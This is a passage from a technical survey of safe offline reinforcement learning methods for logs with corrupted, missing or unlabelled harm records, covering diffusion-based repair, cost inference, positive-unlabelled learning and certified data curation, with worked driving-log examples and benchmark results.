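Filtering discards information, which can reduce performance even when the filter makes no mistakes. In *ADG*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) added noise to the states in locomotion data and then deleted exactly the corrupted samples. IQL, the Decision Transformer and three other learners still performed worse than when trained on clean data. The shortfall was largest when only a tenth of the data was available. Deletion particularly hurt sequence models because it left gaps in the trajectories.

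ADG therefore tries to repair corrupted records with diffusion models. A diffusion model learns by adding known amounts of random noise to data and predicting that noise, so that it can later remove noise from new data. If some of its training data are already corrupted, it may learn to reproduce the corruption. ADG deals with this in three stages:

1. Train a first model only at high noise levels, where the added noise largely hides the difference between clean and corrupted records. Then use the amount of noise it predicts in each record to identify the corrupted ones.
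2. Train a second model on the records that appear clean.
3. Use the second model to repair the others, then combine them with the clean records and train any offline learner on the result.

Both models use several steps before and after each record. A position that jumps away from its neighbours and back again is probably wrong, and the right value can be estimated from those neighbours. ADG needs no separate set of trusted records.

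The table shows average scores before and after repair over twelve tasks, with 30 percent of the data corrupted.

| Learner | States, random | States, actions and rewards, random | States, adversarial | States, actions and rewards, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 24.9 → 37.4 | 19.0 → 34.0 | 32.2 → 37.9 | 33.6 → 42.0 |
| Robust IQL | 24.7 → 40.2 | 22.9 → 37.0 | 31.1 → 39.4 | 27.5 → 39.4 |
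| Decision Transformer | 45.0 → 58.3 | 32.7 → 41.0 | 46.2 → 60.4 | 47.8 → 54.1 |
| Robust Decision Transformer | 51.9 → 57.8 | 51.8 → 55.7 | 51.3 → 57.6 | 41.7 → 49.3 |

Repairing the data raised every average. IQL on repaired data beat Robust IQL on unrepaired data in all four columns. The Decision Transformer on repaired data beat its robust version on unrepaired data in three columns, but scored lower (41.0 against 51.8) when random noise affected states, actions and rewards together. Repairing the data can therefore improve results more than changing the learner, though not always.

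The quality of the repair depends on the threshold for calling a record corrupted. On the walking task, Liu, Yang and colleagues got good repairs with thresholds of 0.10 and 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0.05, too little data remained to train the second model well, and at 0.50, too many corrupted records entered its training set. They could check this against the original data, but the owner of a real log usually has no clean copy.

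They didn't test false costs, which would be a different repair problem. Noise makes a state inconsistent with its neighbours, but when every cost is erased from a run of speeding seconds, the states, actions and costs still fit with their neighbours, and only the relation between speed and cost is wrong. A diffusion model could detect that if the log contained enough correctly labelled speeding. If the speed sensor had failed throughout, the log would contain little evidence of the correct relation.

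The case against deletion is also weaker for whole trajectories, because removing a mislabelled drive from BC-Safe's training set leaves no gap in the remaining drives. But if someone can confidently identify a hidden violation, correcting the label is often better than deleting the drive, because BC-Safe will then exclude the drive and a cost critic will gain a true example of harm.

### Choosing demonstrations by their influence

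A small set of trusted examples makes another kind of selection possible. Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, score each robot demonstration by how much it should help a cloned policy imitate a few good ones. They first train a policy on the whole dataset. For each recorded state and action, they then calculate the gradient *g*, which gives the direction in which training on that record would change the network, and scale it to length 1. The score is

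$$\text{score}(s,a)=\max_{(s',a')}\; g(s',a')^{\top}g(s,a)$$

where (*s*′, *a*′) ranges over the trusted examples. A score near 1 means that learning from the record would move the network in almost the same direction as learning from a trusted example.

They use the maximum because a trusted example of grasping is little help in judging a record of opening a cabinet. They then average the scores over each trajectory and keep the trajectories with the highest averages. Selecting single steps worked less well because it picked many near-identical moments, such as grasps, and too few of the movements leading up to them.

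One simulated test used 100 successful and 100 failed attempts to put a drink can into the correct bin, with ten successful attempts as the trusted set. Across the experiments, the method raised success rates by up to 23.2 percent in simulation and 30 percent on real robots over methods that select records by their similarity to trusted examples.

Lee, Min and colleagues filtered out failed demonstrations but did not test false labels or costs. Their score never uses the cost entries, though, so a falsified cost can't change it. For the driving log, a company could check ten careful drives against video, then look for other drives that would train a model to behave similarly. A drive that speeds on a road included in the ten should score poorly even if its recorded cost is zero, but a careful drive on a road not included might score poorly too.

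Averaging over a whole trajectory could hide short violations. Suppose a 600-second drive has 12 dangerous seconds that score −0.2, while the other seconds score 0.6. The drive averages 0.584, barely below the 0.6 of a careful drive, but it is unsafe under a cost limit of 10. An attempt that drops the can or puts it in the wrong bin may differ from a successful one for more of its length, so it should be easier to detect.

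The number of trajectories to keep also matters. Lee, Min and colleagues keep as many as there are successful demonstrations, or half the dataset if that number is unknown. Only 300 of the 1,000 invented drives are safe, so keeping half would include at least 200 unsafe ones, even if every drive were scored perfectly. Their method cannot estimate the right number, and unlike Haroon and Fleming's selection method, it gives no statistical guarantee about what fraction of the kept drives is unsafe.

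## Inferring harm when no step carries a harm label

Most of the defences so far start from a log that labels how harmful each step was, even if some of the labels are false. Many logs don't have these labels. A haulage company may know only which trips a supervisor stopped, or may have only records of drives that other motorists reported as reckless. Several recent methods use evidence like this to estimate the harm of each step, then train a policy on the estimates. One wrong label in the evidence can distort the estimates for hundreds of steps.

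### One stop mark per trajectory

*Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* proposes a method, RCI, for logs in which a supervisor or an automatic monitor stops each unsafe trajectory at its first violation. The record ends there, so an unsafe trajectory has a total cost of 1 and a safe one has a total cost of 0. The expected total cost is therefore the probability of a violation.

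A cost critic could learn from the stop marks directly, but it would see a cost only at the very last step of an unsafe trajectory and would learn little about what led up to it. RCI spreads the cost over the earlier steps:

1. Train a sequence model *Ĉ* to read a trajectory and predict its total cost.
2. Give the model longer and longer openings of each trajectory, and record how its prediction changes. The change at a step becomes the cost of that step.
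3. Add the model's remaining error to the last step, so that the costs sum exactly to the label.
4. Train a constrained learner, such as BCQ-Lag, on the new costs.

If τ₀:ₜ is the trajectory up to step *t*, the inferred cost is

$$\tilde c_t=\hat C(\tau_{0:t})-\hat C(\tau_{0:t-1})+\delta_t$$

where the correction δ is *C*(τ) − *Ĉ*(τ) at the last step and zero before it. The table works through five seconds of an invented drive, first with the correct label and then with the stop mark missing.

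| Second | Event | Predicted total | Cost if labelled unsafe | Cost if labelled safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steady driving | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | Steady driving | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3 | Car speeds up behind a lorry | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 4 | Gap closes | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 5 | Gap falls below the safe distance | 0.90 | 0.30 | −0.70 |
| Sum | | | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The correct label puts most of the cost on the seconds when the car was closing in on the lorry. The false label changes the correction from +0.10 to −0.90 and gives the most dangerous second a negative cost, as if it made up for the earlier risk.

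The sum is exact however bad the model is, because the successive differences cancel, leaving only the final prediction, which the correction replaces with the label. The paper proves that redistribution therefore changes neither which policies meet the cost limit nor which policy is best. But the proof concerns the recorded totals. If a total is false, RCI reproduces it exactly, even when the evidence available to the model supported a different prediction.

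A critic that averages over similar drives would reduce the error. If one in ten such drives lacked its stop mark and the predictions stayed the same, the last second would have an average cost of 0.20 instead of 0.30. The correction could also help flag possible labelling errors, although RCI doesn't use it that way. A drive with a correction of −0.90 is labelled safe, but the model predicts that it is unsafe, so someone should probably watch the video.

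The proof also adds up costs without discounting, whereas most learners give later costs less weight. With a discount factor of 0.99, a cost of 1 at step 100 counts as 0.37 at the start of the trajectory, but as 0.61 if RCI moves it to step 50. The learner's constraint can therefore change even when every label is correct.

### Two noise tests on a simulated highway

The main experiments used a simulated highway and a simulated robot arm, with 5,000 recorded episodes for each. RCI reduced violation rates roughly fivefold, with no statistically significant loss of reward. The comparison methods used the same learner, BCQ-Lag, with different costs. Sparse used the stop marks as they were, and Hazard used a classifier trained to recognise unsafe steps.

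The experimenters also ran the two earlier noise tests on the highway, moving the stop marks by up to 15 steps or reversing 20 percent of the trajectory labels. Rewards stayed stable in both tests, and violation rates rose more sharply for Sparse and Hazard than for RCI. The paper plots these results without giving values, and each comes from three training runs, so the size of RCI's advantage is uncertain.

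RCI should cope well with moved marks, largely because its sequence model trains on the total cost, which is 1 wherever the mark is. Sparse instead puts the whole cost on whichever step is marked.

The reversed labels are a harder test, but like the two-way flips discussed earlier, they can also make a learner more cautious. If a policy causes a violation on 10 percent of trips, reversing 20 percent of the labels raises the apparent rate to 26 percent, whereas losing 20 percent of the stop marks would lower it to 8 percent. RCI's result therefore doesn't show that it would still work if the only errors were missing stop marks.

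Omissions with a common source would be even worse. If one depot never records its stops, the sequence model can learn that this depot's habits are harmless. The model would then predict values close to zero for those drives, and the corrections would also be close to zero, so the warning sign would disappear.

RCI also finds associations, not causes, as the paper acknowledges. If drivers usually brake hard just before a supervisor stops the trip, the predicted cost will jump when they brake, and RCI will assign the cost to braking.

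### Labels that accept or reject a trajectory

Low, Gong and Kumar (2026), in *TraCeS*, start from labels that say only whether a trajectory, or the part of it so far, was acceptable. Their learner knows neither the costs nor the cost limit. A model gives each step a factor between 0 and 1, and the product of the factors is the estimated probability that no violation has happened yet:

$$\hat P(\text{no violation by } t)=\prod_{k=0}^{t}\hat P_k, \qquad \tilde c_t=-\ln \hat P_t$$

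Factors of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.50 multiply to a probability of 0.49, and their negative logarithms give step costs of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.69. These costs can't be negative, so a later step can't cancel an earlier violation. TraCeS doesn't force the product to match the label. A false label shifts the estimate in the wrong direction, but similar trajectories with correct labels can offset the shift.

To make at least 90 percent of trajectories acceptable, TraCeS keeps the average total of these costs at or below −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. This is a little stricter than necessary. If half the trajectories had a probability of 1 of being acceptable and half had 0.8, the average probability would be exactly 0.9, but the average cost would be 0.112 and the policy would exceed the limit.

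The inferred costs tend to peak where the true cumulative cost crosses the limit. In the invented driving log, where the limit is 10, the eleventh violation might therefore receive most of the inferred cost, although it was no worse than the first.

TraCeS trains online, so the policy keeps producing new trajectories, and someone labels the ones the model is least certain about. In the noise test, Low and colleagues allowed 1,000 labelled trajectories per run and gave each labelled part a fixed chance of being mislabelled, in either direction. The table shows the normalised cost, calculated from their results and the limit of 25.

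| Task | No errors | 5% | 10% | 20% | Change in reward, 0 to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (four-legged robot) | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.69 | −7% |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 0.72 | 1.36 | 1.09 | 1.96 | −8% |
| AntRun | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 1.03 | −37% |
| CarRun | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.47 | 1.10 | −19% |

Low and colleagues conclude that cost stayed near or below the limit in every task with up to 10 percent of labels wrong. This understates the hopper's cost, which was 36 percent over the limit when only 5 percent were wrong. With 20 percent wrong, cost exceeded the limit in three of the four tasks. The results also varied widely between runs. The hopper's average cost at 20 percent was 49, with a standard deviation of 55.

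The test is easier in one respect than its percentages suggest. TraCeS had a label for every 20 steps, so a 1,000-step episode would have 50. If a violation happened halfway through, about 25 later labels should mark the trajectory as unacceptable. With independent errors, most of them still would, but a broken sensor would make all of them wrong.

Low and colleagues also tried a single label at the end of each episode, which is closer to what many real logs contain. Even with 5,000 trajectories and no false labels, two of four tasks exceeded the limit. The average cost was 50.8 for a simulated running robot and 26.6 for AntRun.

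In a small additional study, a human labeller marked whether the running robot fell within 150 steps. After training on 100 labelled trajectories per run, TraCeS kept the robot upright in 20 of 30 test episodes. RLSF, which also learns costs from feedback, kept it upright in 15, and a simpler model did so in 10.

### A folder of bad examples

Sometimes the only evidence of harm is a small set of trajectories known to be bad, such as drives that led to an accident. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) combines such a set with a larger collection of unlabelled trajectories, some safe and some not. It trains fully offline and uses no recorded rewards or costs.

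It compares groups of trajectories, called bags. One bag comes from the bad set and the other from the unlabelled set, and a cost model learns to give the bad bag the higher average cost. If a share α of the unlabelled trajectories is safe, the chance that a bag of *K* contains at least one safe trajectory is

$$1-(1-\alpha)^K$$

In the invented driving log, α is 0.3, so a bag of eight drives contains at least one safe drive 94 percent of the time. Burnwal and colleagues treat this as the probability that the unlabelled bag has the lower cost, which requires all bad trajectories to have similar costs. Otherwise, a bag with one safe drive and seven extreme violations could cost more than a bag of eight mild ones.

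Large bags help even without that assumption. The 700 unsafe drives have an average cost of 30, and the whole log averages 22.2. If individual costs are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 15, an unsafe drive has a higher cost than a random one only 64 percent of the time. With bags of 16, the unsafe bag has the higher average 93 percent of the time, and with bags of 128, the size used in the main experiments, it almost always does.

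The policy then clones the unlabelled trajectories, giving less weight to those with a high estimated cost. The table shows how much more cost each policy incurred than COptiDICE, which had the true costs and rewards. A negative number means the policy incurred less.

| Task | Cloning all unlabelled data | Best of three other methods | SafeMIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robot | 14.7 | 6.9 | 1.2 |
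| Swimming robot | 89.8 | 60.4 | 10.2 |
| Four-legged robot | 38.5 | 25.7 | 0.9 |
| Circling | 83.4 | 4.8 | 39.2 |
| Reaching goals | 10.3 | 11.0 | 5.6 |
| Pressing buttons | −10.7 | −15.4 | −10.3 |

SafeMIL did much better than the other methods on the three robots with speed limits. On circling, it incurred less cost than plain cloning and two of the three other methods, but far more than the best one. A policy that matches COptiDICE can still be unsafe, because COptiDICE averaged 2.65 times the cost limit on this suite in the DSRL comparison. The unlabelled data were also unusually clear-cut, because they mixed trajectories from only the lowest-cost and highest-cost quarters of each dataset.

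*OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) drops that restriction and includes trajectories of every cost. OSIL also trains offline and learns to rank bad trajectories above unlabelled ones. Its cost model learns similar internal representations for steps that occur close together, which usually lowered the policy's cost. OSIL then trains a cost critic on the inferred costs and adds the critic's estimate to behaviour cloning as a penalty.

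Burnwal and colleagues tested OSIL's robustness to mislabelling by replacing some of the 50 bad trajectories in the circling task with random ones from the unlabelled set. OSIL still outperformed the other methods with 20 percent replaced, but its performance declined as the share rose from 0 to 50 percent. This is consistent with the average costs, which were 248 for the bad trajectories and 130 for the unlabelled ones. Replacing half the bad set would reduce the difference from 118 to about 59, so the bad set would still be worse on average.

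These errors are false alarms. Hidden violations, the opposite error, would be in the unlabelled set, where OSIL and SafeMIL already allow for unsafe trajectories. This gives them an advantage over BC-Safe, which clones every trajectory that isn't marked as unsafe, but the advantage shrinks as the unsafe share of the unlabelled set grows. If 95 percent of the unlabelled drives were unsafe, their average cost would be 28.7, barely below the bad set's 30.

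A gap in the bad set is more dangerous. If motorists report speeding but never tailgating, nothing in the bad set trains the cost model to penalise tailgating, and the policy may copy it, a risk Burnwal and colleagues warn of. OSIL's results also got worse as they cut the bad set from 50 trajectories to 5. When they filled the bad set with trajectories that had high costs but low rewards, none of the methods learned a safe policy on either task tested.

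### Comparing pairs of trajectories

People may find it easier to say which of two drives was safer than to give either a number. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, train a cost model on such comparisons, together with a safe-or-unsafe label for each trajectory. The standard approach, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the difference between two estimated costs into the probability that a person prefers the first trajectory:

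$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat C(\tau_2)-\hat C(\tau_1))}}$$

A correct ranking doesn't determine the average cost. Three drives with costs of 2, 8 and 50 rank in the same order as three with costs of 2, 8 and 12. The first group averages 20 and the second 7.3, so only the second meets a limit of 10. Li and colleagues argue that Bradley-Terry models tend to underestimate rare, very high costs. In their experiments, a policy trained with the standard model exceeded the cost limit on five of six robot tasks.

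The remedy is a "dead zone", which requires the estimated cost of an unsafe trajectory to exceed the threshold by a margin. With the dead zone and another term that encourages varied cost estimates, the average cost was within the limit on all six tasks. Too large a margin made the policy needlessly cautious.

The cost model trains offline on 18,000 queries, then online on another 2,000 as the policy learns in the simulator. When Li and colleagues left out the online queries, the policy still trained online but exceeded the cost limit on both tasks they tested, with a cost of 22.7 against a limit of 20 and 37.5 against a limit of 35. Labelling errors didn't cause the excess, because the simulated labels came from the true costs.

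Li and colleagues name their assumption of noise-free feedback as a limitation. If, for example, people reversed 30 percent of their answers at random, a clearly safer drive would be preferred only 70 percent of the time when compared with a more dangerous one. Fitting the formula to that pair alone would give costs that differ by ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, however dangerous the worse drive was. Noise would therefore shrink the highest costs, which the dead zone is meant to raise. A labeller who consistently failed to notice tailgating would do more damage, because repeated comparisons would reinforce the mistake.

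The table shows how much evidence each method used and whether its policy could collect new data.

| Method | Evidence of harm | Policy training | Labels used |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCI | Stop mark on each unsafe trajectory | Offline | 5,000 trajectories |
| TraCeS | Accept or reject | Online | 1,000 trajectories in the noise test |
| SafeMIL | Set of bad trajectories | Offline | 50 bad trajectories |
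| OSIL | Set of bad trajectories | Offline | 50 bad trajectories |
| Preference-based inference | Comparisons and safe-or-unsafe labels | Online | 20,000 queries |

TraCeS's tolerance of false labels may not carry over to a fixed log, because an offline learner gets no labels for new trajectories. In TraCeS, if the policy starts to exploit an action that the cost model wrongly scores as safe, new trajectories will include that action and most of their labels will be correct.

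### Unlabelled does not mean unsafe

Some companies have the opposite kind of evidence, a small set of drives that someone has checked and found safe. Training a classifier with the checked drives as safe examples and all the others as unsafe mislabels every safe drive that nobody checked. If an inspector has confirmed 30 of the 300 safe drives in the invented log, the other 970 include 270 safe ones, so 28 percent of the examples labelled unsafe are actually safe. The reverse problem occurs when a company has a folder of accidents and treats all other drives as safe. If the folder contains 100 of the 700 unsafe drives, two-thirds of the remaining 900 are unsafe too.

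Statisticians call this positive-unlabelled learning. Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026), in *DexDICE*, describe the unlabelled data as a mixture. Let *d*_S, *d*_N and *d*_U be how often a given state-action pair appears in safe, unsafe and unlabelled data, and let η be the safe share of the unlabelled data. Then

$$d_U=\eta\, d_S+(1-\eta)\, d_N$$

A classifier can estimate the ratio of *d*_S to *d*_U from the checked and unlabelled data, and this ratio can be used to rank actions from most to least likely to be safe. The cutoff between safe and unsafe actions also depends on η, so the ratio alone doesn't determine it.

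Suppose overtaking on a bend makes up 2 percent of the steps in safe drives and 3 percent of all unlabelled steps. The share of these manoeuvres that comes from safe data is η*d*_S/*d*_U, which is 20 percent if η is 0.3 and 60 percent if η is 0.9, even though the log is the same in both cases.

The log does set an upper limit on η. If another manoeuvre makes up 4 percent of safe steps but only 2 percent of unlabelled ones, η can't exceed 0.5, or the safe drives alone would contribute more of that manoeuvre than the log contains. But the mixture formula gives no lower limit above zero. Finding η requires checking a random sample of the unlabelled drives or knowing the violation rate from another source.

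The checked drives must also represent safe driving in general. If the inspector watched only daytime videos, careful night driving would appear only among the unlabelled examples, so the classifier would rate it as probably unsafe.

SafeMIL and OSIL avoid part of this problem because they assume only that the bad set is worse on average than the unlabelled set. They can learn a ranking without knowing η, but a user who wants to discard the unsafe trajectories still has to choose a cutoff.

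### When recording stops before the harm

Sometimes a log contains no violations, even unlabelled ones. If a safety driver always takes over a second before the car gets too close, no recorded step breaks the rule. Labelling every trip as safe is then correct, but the log has no example of the harm that the policy must avoid.

The methods above have little to learn from in this case. RCI's sequence model would predict a cost of zero for every trajectory, and all of TraCeS's factors could be 1. SafeMIL and OSIL would have no bad set. A cost critic trained only on recorded costs could estimate zero for everything, including a collision absent from its training data. BCQ-Lag's penalty weight would then fall to zero, leaving only its bias toward actions like those in the dataset to keep the policy safe.

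Absent and hidden violations therefore need different remedies. Staying close to the log protects well against violations if the log contains none, but reproduces them if they are present and unlabelled. Checking a random sample of drives against video can help distinguish the two cases, because hidden violations should eventually turn up in the sample.

A company could treat each take-over by the safety driver as a stop mark and use RCI to assign costs to the seconds before it. If the log instead mixes the driver's braking with the ordinary actions, it will contain many dangerous approaches that end well, and a learner may come to treat them as harmless.

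Another option is to supply the missing costs by definition. DexDICE, an offline method from Seo and colleagues, does this in effect. It learns from safe but possibly slow demonstrations, fast but possibly unsafe ones, and unlabelled data. Its constraint is equivalent to assigning zero cost to every state-action pair that safe demonstrators could produce and a positive cost to all others. Because the demonstrations are limited, a classifier estimates which pairs safe demonstrators could produce. The policy then imitates the fast demonstrations as closely as it can while staying within those pairs.

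The constraint limits which actions the policy may take but not how often it takes them. Suppose careful drivers use the motorway on 5 percent of trips and fast drivers always use it. A policy trained with a penalty for any difference from the careful drivers would mostly keep to the back roads. A policy trained with DexDICE could use the motorway every time, because the safe data includes careful driving on the motorway.

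Seo and colleagues prove that the ideal solution, which satisfies the constraint exactly, has a high probability of never entering an unsafe region. In practice, the classifier's errors weaken this guarantee, and a hidden violation in the safe set would too. If a driver who seems careful regularly follows too closely and the inspector misses it, DexDICE may give tailgating a cost of zero and allow the policy to do it on every trip.

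## Certifying a training set from a small labelled sample

The safety of a policy trained on inferred harm depends on how accurate the inference is. Haroon and Fleming also infer a safety score, but they use it only to propose which trajectories to keep. They then test the proposal on a random sample of labelled trajectories. If the evidence is strong enough, their procedure, called certified safety curation, certifies that at most 25 percent of the kept trajectories are unsafe. Otherwise, it issues no certificate.

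The procedure relies on judgements about which of two short clips is safer and whether a whole trajectory exceeded the cost limit. It never uses the cost entries in the log, so erasing them cannot affect the result. The certificate describes what a dataset contains, whereas certificates against changed records bound how much tampering can alter a policy.

### From clips to a ranking

The full procedure has six steps:

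1. Ask a labeller which of two short clips is safer. The experiments used 1,000 pairs of 30-step clips per task.
2. Train a network to give every state a safety value, so that the clip with the higher total is more likely to be the one judged safer. This uses the Bradley-Terry formula.
3. Score each trajectory by the average value of its states.
4. Draw 200 trajectories at random from the whole log and ask auditors whether each one exceeded the cost limit.
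5. Test the top 15 percent of the ranking, then the top 20 percent, and so on down to the top 70 percent. Stop at the first failure and keep the last selection that passed.
6. Clone the selection.

The values of single states are unreliable because the comparisons constrain only each clip's total, and the clips covered 1.4 to 4.2 percent of the states in each dataset. Averaging over a trajectory cancels much of the noise.

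Selecting whole trajectories can also help even when the values are exact. Suppose 20 percent of drivers give way at every junction and the rest give way 70 percent of the time. Then 76 percent of the recorded actions at each junction are safe, and a clone that reproduced this share would get through 20 junctions safely on only 0.4 percent of trips. Keeping only the drives with no violation would recover the consistently careful drivers. Haroon and Fleming prove a general version of this argument. In their experiments, a clone trained on every safe segment, including those from unsafe trajectories, stayed within the limit on only two of fifteen tasks, even with correct labels.

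### One test, worked through

In the invented log of 1,000 drives, the top 15 percent of the ranking is 150 drives. This selection breaks the 25 percent limit if it contains at least 38 unsafe drives. About 30 of the 200 audited drives should fall within it. The test calculates the probability that the auditors would find so few unsafe drives among those 30 if the selection contained 38.

Let *N* be the size of the selection, *U* the smallest number of unsafe trajectories that breaks the limit, *m* the number audited within the selection and *k* the number of those found unsafe. The probability is

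$$p=\sum_{i=0}^{k}\frac{\binom{U}{i}\binom{N-U}{m-i}}{\binom{N}{m}}$$

This is the hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing without replacement from a finite collection. It is exact, so the test needs no assumption about how costs are distributed. The selection passes if *p* is at most 0.10.

| Unsafe drives among the 30 audited | *p* | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.005 | Pass |
| 3 | 0.022 | Pass |
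| 4 | 0.068 | Pass |
| 5 | 0.162 | Fail |

Suppose the auditors find four. The top 15 percent passes, and the top 20 percent, which has 200 drives, is tested next. If 40 of these are audited and seven are unsafe, *p* is 0.136 and the test fails, so the company keeps the first 150 drives. Seven out of 40 is only 17.5 percent, so the larger selection may well have been within the limit, but the sample was too small to show it.

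Testing twelve selections would normally create twelve opportunities for a false pass. The fixed order avoids this problem, as *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) showed for a broad class of such procedures. The procedure can issue a false certificate only if it passes the first selection in the sequence that breaks the limit. The chance of that is at most 10 percent, however many tests follow. This guarantee holds only if the user fixes the ranking and the order before seeing the audit labels.

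The usual alternative, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 10 percent allowance among all twelve tests. The first selection would then pass only if at most two of the 30 drives were unsafe, instead of four. On one navigation task, the Bonferroni correction certified a selection in 30 percent of repeated audits, while testing in a fixed order did so in 65 percent.

If the first test fails, the procedure returns a selection marked as uncertified. It uses the 200 labels to calculate a cautious lower bound on the share of the log that is safe, then keeps that share from the top of the ranking. In the invented log, if 60 of the 200 audited drives were safe, it would keep about the top 26 percent, which is more than the 15 percent that failed the test.

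### What the guarantee promises

Write *S* for the selection, α for the limit on its unsafe fraction (0.25) and δ for the permitted error rate (0.10). The guarantee is

$$\Pr\big(\text{a certificate is issued and } \mathrm{unsafe}(S)>\alpha\big)\le\delta$$

This is a joint error rate, the number of false certificates as a share of all audits, including those that end in refusal. A user who holds a certificate needs to know the share of issued certificates that are false. This conditional rate can be much higher.

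Haroon and Fleming measured both rates by redrawing the audit sample 2,000 times for each trained score. The table shows the results for 200 labels. PointGoal and CarGoal are navigation tasks for a simple robot and a simulated car, and in the other two tasks, robots run and walk under a speed limit.

| Task | Audits that certify | Audits that certify falsely | Certificates that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
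| PointGoal1 | 65% | 4.3% | 7% |
| Walker2d | 49% | 0.2% | 0% |
| CarGoal1 | 33% | 4.2% | 13% |
| HalfCheetah | 24% | 4.7% | 20% |
| PointGoal2 | 5% | 4.7% | 100% |

Every certificate issued for PointGoal2 is false, because even its best selection exceeds the limit and only a misleading sample can produce a certificate. PointGoal2 still satisfies the guarantee, which limits how often a certificate is both issued and false. The highest such rate in any setting was 0.078, for CarGoal1 with 400 labels.

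Dividing δ by the chance of certification gives an upper bound on the conditional rate. For PointGoal1 this is 0.10/0.65, or about 15 percent. For PointGoal2 the result is above 1, so the bound is useless. A user can estimate the chance of certification from the same 200 labels, but the estimate is too high where certificates are rare. The bound calculated from this estimate held in all 24 settings where at least a tenth of audits led to certification, but in only one of the other 16.

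The chance of getting a certificate depends mainly on how far the best selection's unsafe fraction is below the 25 percent limit. On PointGoal1, where it was 12.7 percentage points below, 140 labels were enough for an even chance. On CarGoal2, where it was 3.7 points below, an even chance required 1,064 labels. If no selection is within the limit, more auditing doesn't help.

The guarantee also covers only one audit of one log. A company that kept drawing new samples until one passed could eventually certify a bad log. If each audit had a 10 percent chance of wrongly passing the log, ten independent audits would produce at least one false certificate 65 percent of the time.

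### Results on fifteen tasks

Policies from the full procedure stayed within the cost limit on twelve of fifteen DSRL tasks, as many as BC-Safe, which needs a label for every trajectory. The procedure's 200 labels covered between 5 and 22 percent of each dataset.

Only four of the twelve safe policies came from certified selections. The other eight came from the fallback, so their safety cannot be attributed to the certificate. The set of certified tasks was also partly due to luck, since HalfCheetah was certified but would pass only about one audit in four.

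The ranking mattered. Random selections of the same size as the truly safe subset gave unsafe policies on fourteen of the fifteen tasks, and selections of the best-rewarded trajectories did so on all fifteen. The clip comparisons mattered less, since a classifier trained only on the 200 labels produced safe policies on eleven tasks. Labels used to train the classifier could not also certify its selection, but using 100 for training and 100 for the audit led to certificates in 9 percent of runs, compared with 11 percent for the full procedure. A company without clip comparisons could therefore still use this kind of audit.

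Haroon and Fleming also dropped the lower-reward half of each certified selection before cloning. This could at most double the unsafe fraction, if every unsafe trajectory were in the half that remained. Cost still stayed within the limit on all four tasks. On Hopper, where the selection had not been certified, the same step raised the average cost to 82 against a limit of 20.

Without retuning, the procedure also kept cost within the limit on five BulletSafetyGym tasks. On one of them, a drone task, the policy was safe mostly because it achieved very little, with reward falling from 383 to 42.

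### Retraining other learners on certified data

Any learner can use a certified selection. Haroon and Fleming retrained CDT on three selections for each of the four certified tasks, with three training runs per selection. All 36 runs stayed within the cost limit, including those on three selections whose true unsafe fraction was above 25 percent. The table gives the cost for one selection per task, with the reward in brackets.

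| Task (cost limit) | CDT, all data | CDT, certified data | Clone, certified data |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (20) | 5 (2,756) | 1 (2,048) | 3 (2,104) |
| Walker2d (20) | 1 (2,712) | 3 (2,686) | 2 (2,652) |
| CarGoal1 (25) | 36.9 (26.1) | 6.8 (7.5) | 8.4 (8.5) |
| PointGoal1 (25) | 36.8 (20.2) | 5.4 (5.2) | 8.8 (7.5) |

CDT was already safe on the first two tasks. Curation made it safe on only two others, where it also lost more than 70 percent of its reward. Lowering CDT's cost target could not have achieved the same result. On CarGoal1, a target of 5 gave a cost of 40.9, slightly higher than the 37.8 at a target of 25.

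The training runs on certified data did not use CDT's extra training examples, which can multiply a single false record. Leaving them out doesn't explain the improvement, because CDT trained on all the data without them still had costs of 52.1 on CarGoal1 and 47.0 on PointGoal1.

The team also retrained CPL, which learns a policy directly from comparisons of clips. It stayed within the limit in 28 of 36 runs, and all eight failures were on Walker2d.

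Raising the limit on the unsafe fraction to 40 percent allowed training sets for eight tasks to be certified, but some learners were safe on them more often than others. Of 24 selections, cloning was safe on 22, CPL on 17 and CDT on 14. On CarGoal1, as the true unsafe fraction rose from 29 to 32 and then 36 percent, CDT's cost rose from 17.5 to 18.9 and then 36.2, while cloning's cost stayed between 8.7 and 9.5. On PointGoal1, CDT had a cost of 41.5 when trained on the main selection, which was higher than when it was trained on all the data.

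The difference comes from what each learner does with a minority of the records. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, derive the policy that a return-conditioned model approaches with unlimited data. Let β(*a*|*s*) be the share of records in state *s* that take action *a*, and *g* the return requested. Then

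$$\pi(a\mid s,g)=\beta(a\mid s)\,\frac{P(g\mid s,a)}{P(g\mid s)}$$

Cloning learns β itself. A return-conditioned model multiplies it by a factor that favours actions associated with the requested return.

Suppose 30 percent of the drivers at a junction rush through and 70 percent wait. Rushing leads to the requested return 40 percent of the time and waiting 10 percent. A clone that reproduced the records would rush 30 percent of the time, and one that took the most common action would always wait. The return-conditioned model would rush 63 percent of the time. If only 10 percent of the drivers rushed, it would still rush 31 percent of the time, so it needs much cleaner data to be about as safe as the first clone. Haroon and Fleming ran their clones on the average of the learned action distribution, which also lets the safe majority outweigh a minority.

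A cost target should counteract this pull by making the model avoid trajectories with high recorded costs, but CDT's target had little effect on the navigation tasks, and hidden violations would weaken it further. If the unsafe quarter of a certified selection had its costs erased, those trajectories would be recorded as both safe and well rewarded. The certificate would still be true, but nobody has tested whether CDT would still be safe after training on such data, because the retraining experiments used correct cost entries.

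The pattern has exceptions too. On one selection for Swimmer, a swimming robot with a cost limit of 20, CDT's cost was 18 and the clone's was 96.

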